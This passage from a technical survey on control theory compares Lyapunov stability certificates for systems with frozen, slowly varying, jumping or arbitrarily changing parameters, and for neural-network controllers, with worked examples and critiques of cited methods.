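whose weights vary less, tolerates about 0.43. No certificate can reach 0.6, because η could then alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, which keeps the state from settling. The true limit for this system lies somewhere between 0.43 and 0.6.

With the second certificate, V goes to zero whenever the average of |δ| stays below about 0.105, even if some individual changes are larger. The weights are never below 0.5, so one step multiplies V by at most 0.81·(1 + 2|δ|), which is at most 0.81·exp(2|δ|). The exponents add when these factors are multiplied over many steps, so the bound on V depends on the average of |δ|. A steady drift of 0.1 per step meets the condition on the average, and so does one jump across the whole interval every ten steps.

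### The rate term in continuous time

In continuous time the parameter has a rate of change, θ̇, instead of a change per step. For V = x'P(θ)x, the product rule gives

V̇ = x'(M(θ)'P(θ) + P(θ)M(θ))x + x'(θ̇₁·∂P/∂θ₁ + … + θ̇ₖ·∂P/∂θₖ)x.

The first term is the one for a frozen parameter. The second is the price of change.

A mass on a spring shows where the second term comes from. Let s be the position and v the velocity, with stiffness κ and damping c, so that v̇ = −κs − cv. Twice the energy is V = κs² + v², and

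V̇ = κ̇s² − 2cv².

Damping removes energy, but a spring that stiffens while stretched adds some. If the spring stiffens whenever the mass is far out and softens as it passes the centre, the oscillation can grow, although the system is stable at every fixed stiffness. (This V does not fall strictly when v = 0. Adding a small multiple of sv repairs that if κ changes slowly enough.)

Checking the corners of the set of rates is enough to guarantee a decrease for every rate within given limits. For fixed x and θ, V̇ is affine in θ̇, and an affine function on a box is largest at a corner. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument for certificates represented by neural networks. The dependence on θ itself still requires the convexity conditions or one of the other methods for frozen parameters. If k parameters each have their own range and rate limit, combining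 the corners of the ranges with those of the rate limits gives 2ᵏ·2ᵏ = 4ᵏ decrease conditions.

If the parameter can change arbitrarily fast, P must be constant. Otherwise, x'(∂P/∂θᵢ)x is nonzero for some x and some i, and a large enough rate of the right sign would make the second term outweigh everything else. In continuous time, a smooth certificate of this quadratic type therefore reduces to an ordinary common certificate.

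The discrete-time condition with an affine P is also affine in the change δ, so it is again enough to check the corners of the set of permitted changes. Cox and colleagues tested this on their mass, spring and damper. As they raised the limit on the change in stiffness per step, the largest box of parameters they could certify shrank until it matched the one for a common P. The limit on the change in damping had little effect. This may be because the energy function above contains the stiffness but not the damping, so a change in damping does not alter V directly.

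Part of the shrinkage comes from the conditions, not the system. They require a decrease for every combination of parameter value and permitted change, including changes that would take the parameter out of its range. The tests used rate limits of up to 100 per step for a stiffness between 0 and 2. Requiring a decrease under such impossible changes pushes the parameter-dependent part of P towards zero. Once a parameter can cross its whole range in one step, it is better to drop the rate limit and let the next value lie anywhere in the uncertainty set, which leads to poly-quadratic stability below.

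### Rare jumps

Cell-wise certificates suit a parameter that stays in one cell for a long time and then moves to another. Suppose that each step leaves at most a fraction c of V, and that switching certificates multiplies V by at most μ. If the parameter stays in each cell for at least τ steps, V shrinks from one jump to the next whenever

μ·cᵗ < 1 with t = τ, that is, τ > ln μ / ln(1/c).

The required stay τ is called the dwell time.

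For Modares's four rectangles, c is 0.995. The largest jump with the certificates as printed takes η from the first cell to the third, where the weight of x₁ rises from 0.595 to 1.14. This makes μ about 1.92 and the dwell time 130 steps. Dividing the third certificate by 1.14 leaves it valid and reduces the largest factor to 1/0.595, about 1.68, for jumps between any two cells. Then

τ > ln 1.68 / ln(1/0.995) ≈ 103.6,

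so 104 steps between jumps are enough.

That figure depends more on the certificates than on the system. Suppose there are two cells, with P = [1 0; 0 1.7] for η from 0 to 0.5 and P = [1.7 0; 0 1] for η from 0.5 to 1. Each step reduces V to at most 88.3% of its previous value, and a jump between cells multiplies V by at most 1.7, which gives a dwell time of 5 steps. Even that may be pessimistic. The state still decays if η alternates between 0 and 1 and keeps each value for only two steps, because the matrix for the full four-step cycle has a spectral radius of 0.69.

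The state still converges if some stays at a parameter value are shorter than the dwell time, as long as the average stay is longer, because V is at most μⁿcᵏ times its starting value after n jumps in k steps. The state also converges whenever the parameter jumps only finitely many times, although it may grow considerably before the last jump.

Within a cell, η may change arbitrarily fast, because one certificate covers all the values in the cell. But even a slowly drifting parameter could cross the border at 0.5 at every step, and switching certificates that often would void the guarantee. Extending the two cells to 0–0.55 and 0.45–1, so that they overlap, prevents this if the certificate switches only when η leaves its current cell. With the same matrices, each step then leaves at most 94.5% of V, and switches must be at least 10 steps apart (the dwell time). Between two switches η has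 to cross the overlap, which is 0.1 wide, so a drift of up to 0.01 per step is safe. The affine certificate allowed 0.43 per step, so letting P vary smoothly is far better for slow drift.

### Poly-quadratic stability

Jamal Daafouz and Jacques Bernussou introduced a test in 2001 that lets P vary with the parameter and still covers arbitrarily fast change. As before, M₁, …, M_N are the closed-loop matrices at the corners of the uncertainty set, and P(θ) is a weighted average of corner matrices P₁, …, P_N, with the same weights as M(θ). The system is poly-quadratically stable if x'P(θ)x decreases whatever the current parameter and whatever the next one. In the form that Peaucelle and Ebihara, in *Robust stability analysis of discrete-time systems with parametric and switching uncertainties*, give, the condition is that

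Pᵢ − Mᵢ'PⱼMᵢ

be positive definite for every pair of corners i and j, including i = j. Here i stands for the parameter now and j for the parameter after the step.

The proof averages twice. Fix j. By the Schur complement, the condition is equivalent to

[Pᵢ Mᵢ'Pⱼ; PⱼMᵢ Pⱼ]

being positive definite, and this matrix is affine in Pᵢ and Mᵢ together. Averaging over i with the current weights gives a decrease from P(θ(k)) to Pⱼ under M(θ(k)). That inequality is affine in Pⱼ, so averaging over j with the next step's weights gives a decrease from P(θ(k)) to P(θ(k+1)). The two sets of weights are independent, so the parameter may move anywhere in the polytope at each step.

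Taking all the Pᵢ equal gives back the common certificate, so this test accepts everything that quadratic stability accepts. It accepts more for the pair of matrices that showed the cost of the quadratic shape,

M₁ = 0.8·[1 0; 1 0] and M₂ = 0.8·[0 1; 0 −1].

These are stable under every sequence but have no common quadratic certificate. Choose P₁ = [1 0; 0 0.5] and P₂ = [0.5 0; 0 1]. Then Mᵢ'PⱼMᵢ has only one nonzero entry, 0.64·1.5 = 0.96, for every i and j. The four conditions reduce to two matrices,

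- [0.04 0; 0 0.5] for i = 1,
- [0.5 0; 0 0.04] for i = 2,

which are both positive definite. The example with η gains nothing, since no test that covers arbitrary change can succeed once r reaches 0.3.

In the four-state example of Daafouz and colleagues, the uncontrolled system is poly-quadratically stable but not quadratically stable. Their LMIs bound the amplification of disturbances at 8.39 without control and 6.9 with a gain they compute.

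This approach requires one inequality for every pair of corners. With ten parameters, that is more than a million inequalities, compared with 1,024 for a common certificate. Peaucelle and Ebihara show that the slack matrices in the original formulation are unnecessary when the gain is fixed, and omitting them at least keeps each inequality small.

Meijer, Dolk and Heemels (2023), in *Efficient Lyapunov-Based Stabilizability and Detectability Tests*, point out that poly-quadratic stability is sufficient for stability under every parameter sequence but in general not necessary. They also consider controllers that may adjust their gain to the parameter. Their exact condition for such a controller to exist comes with a formula for the gain that uses the current and next parameter values. The current value can be measured in some applications, but the next one is seldom known in advance.

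### Path-complete certificates

The pairwise conditions are one way to link several Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and colleagues describe all such links with a graph. Each node stands for a function Vᵢ, and an arrow from node i to node j with the label M stands for the inequality

Vⱼ(Mx) ≤ λVᵢ(x) for every x,

where λ is a fixed number below 1. The graph is path-complete if, for every finite sequence of the system's matrices, some path along the arrows carries those labels in that order. In that case the system is stable under every sequence.

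This holds because every sequence of k matrices has a path, and chaining the inequalities along it shows that the last function at the final state is at most λᵏ times the first function at the initial state. There are finitely many functions, and on states of a given length their values lie between fixed positive bounds. The state therefore shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the path.

The graph also shows why frozen certificates don't cover parameter changes. With one certificate per parameter value, each node has only an arrow back to itself. A path exists for M₁M₁M₁ but not for M₁ followed by M₂, so the proof holds only until the parameter first changes. A common certificate is a single node with one such loop for every matrix. For poly-quadratic stability, arrows labelled Mᵢ run from node i to every node, including itself, so every sequence has a path.

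In the poly-quadratic graph each node receives an arrow with every label. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the largest of the functions is then a common certificate. The proof is short: if Vⱼ is the largest function after applying Mᵢ, then Vⱼ(Mᵢx) is at most λVᵢ(x), which is at most λ times the largest function before the step. For the pair above, the common certificate is

V(x) = max(x₁² + 0.5x₂², 0.5x₁² + x₂²),

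whose level sets are intersections of two ellipses. So poly-quadratic stability does not contradict the rule that arbitrary change calls for a common certificate. It supplies a common certificate that is not quadratic. If every node instead sends out an arrow with every label, the smallest of the functions is a common certificate.

Other path-complete graphs give less obvious tests. For two matrices, it is enough that one function decreases under M₁, under M₁ followed by M₂, and under M₂ applied twice. No condition on M₂ followed by M₁ is needed, because every sequence splits into those three blocks, apart from at most one M₂ at the start.

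More nodes do not always help. Ahmadi and colleagues identify two-node graphs that succeed only when a single function of the same type would also succeed. They find that certificates that depend on the last few parameter values are among the most powerful. For every system that is stable under all parameter sequences, a certificate of this kind can prove stability using a finite number of past values, but the number needed for a given system is not known in advance.

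The proof needs a path only for sequences that can occur. If the parameter can move only to a neighbouring cell in one step, the proof can omit the arrows between distant cells, and the remaining inequalities are easier to satisfy.

### Matching the certificate to the parameter

The table gives the condition for each assumption in discrete time, together with the result for η between 0 and 1 and no input.

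| The parameter | What the certificate must satisfy | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | P(θ), or one certificate per cell, decreases at each fixed θ | Stable |
| Slow: changes by at most ν per step | P(θ) decreases even when the next step uses P(θ+δ), for every permitted δ | Stable for ν up to about 0.43; not for 0.6 |
| Rare jumps between cells | One certificate per cell, and stays long enough to make up for each jump | Stable with 5 steps between jumps (two ellipses) or 104 (four rectangles) |
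| Arbitrary changes | A common certificate of any shape, which poly-quadratic or path-complete conditions can supply | Not stable; η would have to stay strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 |

The same distinction exists for tests based on the structured singular value, which examine the loop separately at each frequency. Seiler, Topcu and colleagues recall in *Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Functions For Linear Systems With Constant Uncertainties* that if such a test succeeds with the same scalings at every frequency, a single quadratic function proves stability for time-varying perturbations too. If the scalings have to change with frequency, the paper constructs a parameter-dependent function that guarantees stability for constant uncertainty. An engineer who lets the software choose new scalings at each frequency is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the parameter is constant.

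A system often combines several of these cases. A vehicle's load may stay constant during a trip while the friction of the road changes from one moment to the next. Treating both as arbitrarily variable would be safe but unnecessarily strict. Peaucelle and Ebihara give LMIs for a mixture of constant and arbitrarily changing parameters. The certificate depends on both kinds, but only the changing ones may take a new value after the step. With two parameters of each kind, there are four corners for the constant parameters, four for the current values of the changing ones and four for their next values, which gives 4·4·4 = 64 inequalities. Treating all four parameters as changing would take 16·16 = 256 inequalities, although each would be smaller because it needs no slack matrix.

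## How are certificates for neural-network controllers adapted to uncertainty?

A neural-network controller computes the input as u = π(x), where π passes the state through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. The closed loop then has no matrix M(θ), so there are no corner matrices to check. Researchers instead either enclose the network in bounds simple enough for an LMI and keep a quadratic certificate, or train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function and then check it over the state space.

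### Enclosing the network in bounds

Most networks apply the same nonlinear function, called the activation, to every weighted sum. A common choice is tanh. For any number z, tanh(z) lies between 0 and z, and control theorists call such a wedge between two lines a sector. If z stays between −1 and 1, the wedge narrows to the one between 0.76z and z. Writing v for tanh(z), this means

(v − 0.76z)(z − v) ≥ 0,

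which is quadratic in z and v. To prove that V falls whenever such inequalities hold, one looks for nonnegative multipliers that make

(fall of V in one step) − (sum of each multiplier times the left side of its inequality)

positive for all nonzero values of the states and the v's. At the values the network can actually produce, the subtracted sum is nonnegative, so V must fall. If V is quadratic and the rest of the system is linear, the whole condition is an LMI in P and the multipliers. Each neuron adds a row to it, so the LMI grows with the network.

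Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, avoided this growth by bounding the network as a whole. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the network's output w is zero at rest, then ‖w‖ ≤ L‖x‖. In discrete time, with x(k+1) = M(θ)x(k) + w, the condition becomes that some γ ≥ 0 makes

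[P − M'PM − γL²I −M'P; −PM γI − P]

positive definite. The upper left block is the decrease matrix from the earlier sections minus γL²I, so the network uses up part of the margin that the common certificate had.

A separate calculation for the running example shows how much. Add a network to A(η) = [0.4 1−η; η 0.4], with η within r of 0.5. One step multiplies the length of the state by at most 0.5 + √(0.16 + r²) + L, so P = I works if L is below

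- 0.1 at r = 0,
- 0.053 at r = 0.2,
- 0 at r = 0.3.

These limits cannot be improved for the whole class of networks if η may vary, because the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (Lx₂, Lx₁) has Lipschitz constant L and prevents convergence as soon as L reaches them. But the test also rejects the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (−0.15x₂, −0.15x₁), which has Lipschitz constant 0.15 and which an earlier section used to restore a common certificate on the full interval. The test rejects this useful feedback because the Lipschitz constant measures only how strongly a controller reacts, not the direction in which it pushes.

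Splitting the controller into a linear gain and a network recovers some of the loss, because the LMI represents the gain exactly. The earlier gain −[0.4 0.5; 0.5 0.4] at least halves the length of the state at every step, so the designer may add any network with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 on the full interval.

Talukder and Kumar use this split for nonlinear systems in continuous time. They write the dynamics as a fixed linear system plus a remainder that contains the nonlinearity, the parameter variation and the network's effect. They bound each partial derivative of the remainder by an interval that holds for all states in a chosen region and all parameters in the set. They then search for a single function x'Px that decreases for every remainder within these bounds. The parameters may change arbitrarily fast.

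For four states and one input, the matrix in their LMI has 28 rows, regardless of the number of neurons or parameters. But using separate intervals loses any link between entries, which in the running example cut the certified range from r = 0.3 to 0.1. In their method, this loss adds to those from the common P and the Lipschitz bound.

Their algorithm starts with a linear controller and a region that contains only the rest point. Each round enlarges the region and L by a fixed amount, adjusts K with P fixed, and then adjusts P with K fixed. The algorithm stops when one of the LMIs has no solution. The largest L found becomes the limit on the network's Lipschitz bound during reinforcement learning. If an update raises the bound above this limit, the algorithm scales down the weights until the bound is within the limit again. Every network that training can produce is therefore certified,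 even if it performs poorly.

The method depends on a good estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. The 2021 version estimated it from the largest row sums of the weight matrices. A 64-by-64 rotation matrix can have a row sum of 8, so the estimate for three such layers can reach 512, even though their product is also a rotation and has a row sum of at most 8. Gu and Kumar (2024), in *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, proved that the same LMI works with Euclidean length and estimated the constant by semidefinite programming. They report that these changes made the bound more than 2,400 times less conservative for their quadcopter. The changes improve only the estimate for the network, and the certificate is still a single quadratic function for all parameter values.

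### A certificate network that receives the parameter

Niloy and colleagues let both the controller and the Lyapunov function depend on the parameter. Their method, Neural-NPV, is named after nonlinear parameter-varying systems, ẋ = f(x, u, θ), in which θ changes at a limited rate. One network computes the input u = π(x, θ). Another computes a vector φ(x, θ), and the Lyapunov function is

V(x, θ) = x'(φφ' + εI)x = (φ'x)² + ε‖x‖²,

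with a small positive constant ε. This V is positive away from rest for any weights, so training only has to make it decrease. The required rate is V̇ ≤ −k₃‖x‖² for a fixed positive k₃, where V̇ includes the rate-of-change term from the previous section.

The controller's last step applies tanh to its output, so the input always stays within the actuator's limits. The controller is also built so that, at the rest point, it returns the input that holds the system there for the current θ, such as the tilt and thrust a drone needs to hold its position in a steady wind.

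Training begins by imitating a set of LQR gains computed at various values of θ, and then searches for violations:

1. Draw random pairs (x, θ) from the region of interest and the uncertainty set.
2. Move each pair in the direction that increases V̇ + k₃‖x‖² fastest, using the worst corner of the rate limits, and push it back if it leaves the allowed set.
3. Store the resulting pairs, and adjust both networks to reduce the violations at all stored pairs.

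This stage stops once fewer than 1% of the pairs violate the condition and the store has stopped growing for 100 rounds.

The next stage searches for a large region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system returns to rest. The candidate region contains the states with V(x, θ) ≤ 1 for every θ. The program now looks for violations inside this region, while an extra term in the training loss lowers V at random states to enlarge it. To find the largest V over θ, the program tries 10 values of θ for the pendulum and a grid of 27 for the quadrotor, with three values for each disturbance force.

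In the pendulum experiment, θ is the effectiveness of the motor, between 0.2 and 1, and it changes by at most 0.1 per unit of time. The comparison method uses sum-of-squares programming with V = x'X(φ, θ)⁻¹x, where φ is now the pendulum's angle and the entries of X are polynomials of degree five. To keep that problem convex, X cannot depend on the angular velocity. The neural method's region is visibly much larger and extends over all angles, though Niloy and colleagues do not report its size.

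The quadrotor has six states, three for position and three for velocity, and θ consists of three disturbance forces between −2 and 2. This experiment includes no comparison with the sum-of-squares methods because they need dynamics that are affine in the input, and the quadrotor's thrust multiplies sines and cosines of the commanded tilt angles. The experiment therefore shows that the neural method applies to a wider class of systems, but the evidence for larger regions comes only from the pendulum.

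On both systems, a search from a million points found violations larger than 0.001 at about 1% of them. Because the search steers towards violations, this is not the share of the region that violates the condition. A million simulated runs from the candidate region all converged, as did a million from the whole region of interest. These runs used only one parameter trajectory per system. The quadrotor's disturbance changed up to about 7.5 times as fast as the limit used in training. Convergence at that speed is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover it.

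The controller needs to know θ at every moment. In the earlier sections, a certificate P(θ) could prove stability for an unknown frozen parameter because the gain K did not use θ. This controller does use θ, so a wrong value produces the wrong input. Niloy and colleagues assume that the disturbance is known and suggest an adaptive estimator for practical use. With an estimator, the condition used in training no longer describes the closed loop exactly, because it leaves out the estimation error. A wrong estimate of a steady wind also moves the rest point.

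### Violations that a million runs did not reveal

For the pendulum, some starting states in the reported region provably do not converge. With θ fixed, the angular acceleration of a pendulum at rest is a continuous function of its angle, because the controller receives the angle through its sine and cosine. For the upright position to be exponentially stable, the acceleration must point toward upright at nearby angles on both sides. The acceleration therefore changes direction between one side and the other along the path through the hanging position, so it is zero at some angle on that path. A pendulum released at rest at that angle stays there instead of converging to upright.

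V̇ is zero at this second rest point, but the condition requires it to be clearly negative, so the condition fails there and, by continuity, in a small neighbourhood. If the second rest point is unstable, almost every random start can still reach the upright position, so simulating more starts would be unlikely to find the exception. A region of attraction for a continuous controller must leave out at least one state, so a claimed region that covers all angles at zero speed cannot be correct.

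For the quadrotor, the shape of V creates a different difficulty. Whatever the weights, V fails to decrease at the required rate at some states arbitrarily close to the target. When the quadrotor is at rest a short distance from the target, ε‖x‖² is not changing at that instant, and neither is the other term, (φ'x)², if φ'x is zero. Close to the target φ is nearly constant, and in three dimensions some positions are always perpendicular to it, so there are states where neither term changes. (If the position part of φ is zero at the target, the second term is too small to help.) The tolerance of 0.001 lets the smallest of these violations pass. They need not prevent convergence, just as a damped spring still comes to rest although its energy stops falling for an instant at each turning point. Using several vectors φ instead of one would avoid the problem.

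The stability argument also has a gap, because a state can leave the candidate region while V decreases. Suppose that V is x₁² + 4x₂² for one parameter value and 4x₁² + x₂² for another. The state (0, 0.5) is in the candidate region because both functions are at most 1 there. Under the first parameter value, the state can move to (0.9, 0), where the first function has fallen from 1 to 0.81 but the second is 3.24. The state has then left the candidate region, where the final stage looked for violations. A proof would have to show that V decreases at every pair (x, θ) with V(x, θ) ≤ 1, which is a larger set. The first stage searched the whole region of interest, so violations in the rest of that set are less likely but still possible.

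### A certificate that corrects the controller

A Lyapunov function V can also constrain the controller's output while the system runs. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) do this for robot arms and call it shielding. Slotine and Li's classical adaptive controller computes the joint torques, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a limited correction. A filter then changes the total torque as little as needed to keep V̇ ≤ −αV, for a chosen rate α.

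Their Lyapunov function is V(x) = x'(LL' + εI)x, where L is now a lower triangular matrix that a network computes from x. This form is richer than the one with a single vector φ, since LL' + εI can be any symmetric matrix with all eigenvalues above ε. The state x contains joint positions, velocities and tracking errors. In the general formulation it also contains the adaptive controller's estimate of the physical parameters, but the experiment with a two-joint arm leaves this estimate out and uses one function for all payloads.

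The filter is cheap because torque τ enters the dynamics affinely, so V̇ = a(x) + b(x)'τ. The requirement is then a single linear inequality, b'τ ≤ c, with c = −a − αV. If the proposed torque violates it, the filter subtracts

[(b'τ − c)/‖b‖²]·b.

For example, let b = (2, 1), c = 1 and τ = (1, 1). Then b'τ = 3 exceeds the limit c by 2, so the filter subtracts 0.4·(2, 1) from τ. The new torque (0.2, 0.6) meets the limit exactly.

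Where b = 0, no torque affects V̇, so V must fall fast enough by itself. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the filter has a solution everywhere if and only if this holds at all such states. Near those states, the formula can produce very large corrections. For example, if b has length 0.001 and the torque exceeds the limit by 0.01, the correction has size 10.

The numbers a and c also depend on the model of the arm, and an unknown payload makes that model wrong. The remedy is to tighten the inequality by the largest possible error in V̇, which is the largest gradient of V times the largest model error. V then decreases exponentially on the true system if the bounds on the gradient and the model error are correct, the tightened inequality has a solution, and the state stays in the region where the bounds hold.

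The main result concerns the two-joint arm with a payload of 0.4 kg. Tracking error fell by 5% compared with the Slotine–Li controller when the filter used a hand-derived Lyapunov function, and by 41% when it used the learned one. The network's correction without any filter also gave 5%, so the hand-derived function added nothing here. With five times the friction, the learned function gave 24%. Training covered payloads from 0 to 1.5 kg, and a separate evaluation of the same trained controller gives a less favourable picture over that range:

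| Payload (kg) | Slotine–Li, normal friction | Learned, normal friction | Slotine–Li, high friction | Learned, high friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.748 |
| 1.2 | 0.626 | 0.794 | 0.581 | 0.791 |
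| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The numbers are root-mean-square tracking errors in radians. With normal friction, the learned version is better at one of eight payloads. Without a payload, its error is 22 radians, about three and a half turns of a joint. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this failure to the large corrections near b = 0.

The 41% improvement also comes from a filter without the margin for model error. With the margin set to 0.5, tracking was 6% worse than the Slotine–Li controller's with normal friction and 13% worse with high friction. The theorem about model error therefore does not apply to the setting with the best tracking.

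In a simulation of a seven-joint arm, the method had an error of 0.165 radians, compared with 0.162 for a controller that knows the arm's exact dynamics. The filter therefore added little error but did not improve accuracy. It intervened in 36% of the steps when training started afresh, and in about 70% when training resumed from an earlier certificate, even after changes to the reward. The older certificate had adapted to the older policy and kept correcting departures from it. Changing the task may therefore require training a new certificate from scratch.

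### What the probabilistic certificate covers

Training checks V̇ + αV ≤ 0 only at sampled states. Cirrincione and Fagiolini claim a bound for all the others: with probability at least 1 − p, the worst violation in a region of dimension d is at most

(average violation over N random samples) + C·(log(1/p)/N)^(1/(d+2)),

where the constant C depends on the region and on how quickly the violation can change between states.

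This bound cannot hold in general. If the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the violation at x is x, the worst violation is 1. As N grows, the average approaches 0.5 and the other term approaches zero, so the bound falls below 1. The proof uses a theorem about averages of random numbers as if it bounded the violation at each individual state.

A valid bound can use the largest sampled violation instead of the average. If every state lies within a distance h of some sample and the violation has Lipschitz constant K, the worst violation is at most the largest sampled one plus Kh. The samples must then cover the whole region. The two-joint arm's state has ten dimensions, so spacing samples a tenth of the region's width apart takes about 10 billion of them. The claimed formula also shrinks very slowly in ten dimensions. Its factor N^(−1/12) is still 0.38 with N = 100,000 samples, and reducing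 it to 0.1 takes a trillion. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call their bound vacuous above ten dimensions.

The statement would be limited even if the bound were correct. The samples are states, and V̇ comes from a learned model of the arm. The payload is not sampled, so the probability does not measure how many payloads the controller can handle. The statement also differs from the guarantees of distributionally robust certificates, which concern changes in the distribution of conditions.

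### Proof by dividing the state space

A continuous condition can be proved by checking finitely many points if its rate of change between them is bounded. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds such bounds into the networks. In the simplest version, the weight matrix of each hidden layer has norm 1, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The product structure then gives explicit bounds on the network's first, second and third derivatives.

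The check uses branch and bound, an algorithm that divides the state space into boxes and tries to prove the condition on each. Suppose a quantity that must stay nonnegative has Lipschitz constant 2 and equals 0.1 at the centre of a box whose corners lie within 0.04 of the centre. The quantity is then at least 0.1 − 2·0.04 = 0.02 throughout the box, which proves the condition there. If the lower bound is negative, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half.

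Second derivatives make larger boxes possible. With the slope at the centre known exactly, the uncertain part of the bound shrinks with the square of the box's size. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes. For a unit cube, a tolerance of 0.001, and bounds of 1 on the first and second derivatives, their formulas give the following orders of magnitude:

| States | Lipschitz constant only | With second derivatives |
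|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6·10¹³ | 1.6·10⁷ |
| 8 | 4·10²⁷ | 4·10¹⁵ |

The better bounds halve the exponent, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of states. Actual runs need far fewer boxes than the worst case because the condition holds by a wide margin in large parts of the state space.

The next table gives the average time to verify that V decreases, for two-layer certificate networks. The comparison programs are dReal, which solves logical formulas over real numbers on a CPU, and α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds through a network layer by layer on a GPU.

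| System | States | Branch and bound, graphics card | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | about 989 s; two of four runs timed out | 4.4 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s | no valid bound |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | about 107 s; three of four runs timed out | no valid bound |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h | no valid bound |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 s | over 6 h | no valid bound |
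| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | internal error |

Larger networks also take longer. For the cart and pole, increasing the number of layers from two to four raises the time from 13 to 78 seconds. For the robot arm, raising the certificate's permitted Lipschitz constant from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the time.

The algorithm behind these proofs may accept a condition that fails by less than the chosen tolerance. It also excludes a small ball around the rest point, partly because the systems in the experiments are subject to a persistent disturbance. The proofs therefore show that the state enters a neighbourhood of the rest point and stays there, but not that it converges to the rest point. For the pendulum, the verified set of starting states covers 72 to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for an LQR controller and 29% for an earlier neural method.

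The experiments by Wei and colleagues use a bounded disturbance, but they also describe how to handle uncertain parameters. They use the same Lyapunov function V(x) for all parameter values and require it to decrease for each one. If the dynamics are affine in the parameter, checking the corners of the uncertainty set is enough. Otherwise, the algorithm must also divide the parameter set, and each parameter adds a dimension.

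### Comparing the checks

Sampling scales best to many dimensions. If none of a million independent random pairs (x, θ) violates the condition, then with 95% confidence at most about three in a million pairs do, regardless of the number of states and parameters. This bound holds only for the sampled distribution, and the few remaining violations can include a second rest point, as in the pendulum example. A gradient search finds violations more efficiently, but its samples are not independent, so the confidence calculation does not apply.

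Sum-of-squares programming gives a proof when the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, treating the parameters θ as additional variables. It cannot be applied directly to a network built from tanh. The matrix needed to write a polynomial of degree 2d in m variables as a sum of squares has (m+d)!/(m!·d!) rows. At degree ten, it has 56 rows with two states and one parameter, and 2,002 with six states and three parameters. The larger matrix has about two million independent entries.

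| Check | What success means | How the parameter enters | Growth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMI with a Lipschitz bound | Proof, with one quadratic V | Through bounds on derivatives | Polynomial in states and inputs, independent of the number of neurons |
| Sampling | Violations are rare among the samples | As another sampled quantity | Little growth with dimension, but no proof |
| Sum of squares | Proof for polynomial models | As an additional variable | Polynomial in the number of variables for a fixed degree, but steep |
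| Branch and bound | Proof up to a tolerance, outside a small ball | At corners if affine, otherwise as more dimensions | Exponential in the number of dimensions |

Branch and bound is the natural candidate for turning Neural-NPV's evidence into a proof, but the quadrotor would be difficult to verify this way. The check would have nine dimensions (six states and three disturbance forces), one more than the example that took 9.5 hours, and it would have to cover eight corners of the rate limits. It would also need bounds on the networks' derivatives. Niloy and colleagues add that existing neural verifiers do not directly support a candidate region defined by a maximum over θ.

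For some systems, removing θ from the inputs of both networks makes the check much smaller. The pendulum's dynamics are affine in the motor effectiveness θ, so for a controller π(x) and a common certificate V(x), it would be enough to check θ = 0.2 and θ = 1, each in two dimensions. If the controller also receives θ, the motor torque θπ(x, θ) is no longer affine in θ, and those two checks don't prove that the certificate is valid for the values between them. This simplification doesn't work for the quadrotor, because different steady winds require different inputs at the target, and a controller that receives only position and velocity can supply only one input there.

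## Where does the uncertainty set come from, and what if it is wrong?

Every certificate so far guarantees that the closed loop is stable if the true parameter lies in the uncertainty set. The Lyapunov calculation does not test whether it does. Engineers often choose the set from data sheets and tolerances, so the guarantee depends on those limits being correct. Domain randomization has the same difficulty. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* notes that how to select the distribution, and how large a gap between model and reality a controller can tolerate, are not well understood. The methods below compute the uncertainty set from measurements instead.

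### Every model that fits the data

Suppose an engineer records states and inputs for T steps while an unknown noise w(k) acts on the system:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k).

For any candidate pair (A, B), this equation gives the noise needed to reproduce the record. *From noisy data to feedback controllers* (van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi, 2020) keeps every candidate whose noise stays within a known bound. A typical bound limits the total energy of the noise by requiring Φ − WW' to be positive semidefinite, where the columns of W are the noise vectors and Φ is a given matrix. The paper assumes nothing about the noise's statistics, so the noise may be correlated over time, but it does assume that the recorded states are exact.

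Their smallest example has one state, one input and three steps. The states are 0, 0, 1, 0, the inputs are −0.5, 0.5, −1.5, and the squared noise values may add up to at most 1. A candidate (a, b) needs the noise values 0.5b, 1 − 0.5b and 1.5b − a. Their squares add up to

E(a, b) = 0.5 + 0.5(b−1)² + (a−1.5b)².

The candidates with E ≤ 1 fill an ellipse that contains the true system, a = b = 1 (where E = 0.75). The gain K = −1.5 gives the closed loop a − 1.5b, whose square is at most E − 0.5 by the formula. So no candidate in the ellipse multiplies the state by more than about 0.71 per step. Three samples are enough to prove stability, even though b could still be anywhere between 0 and 2. Two earlier design methods fail to find a gain K from the same data.

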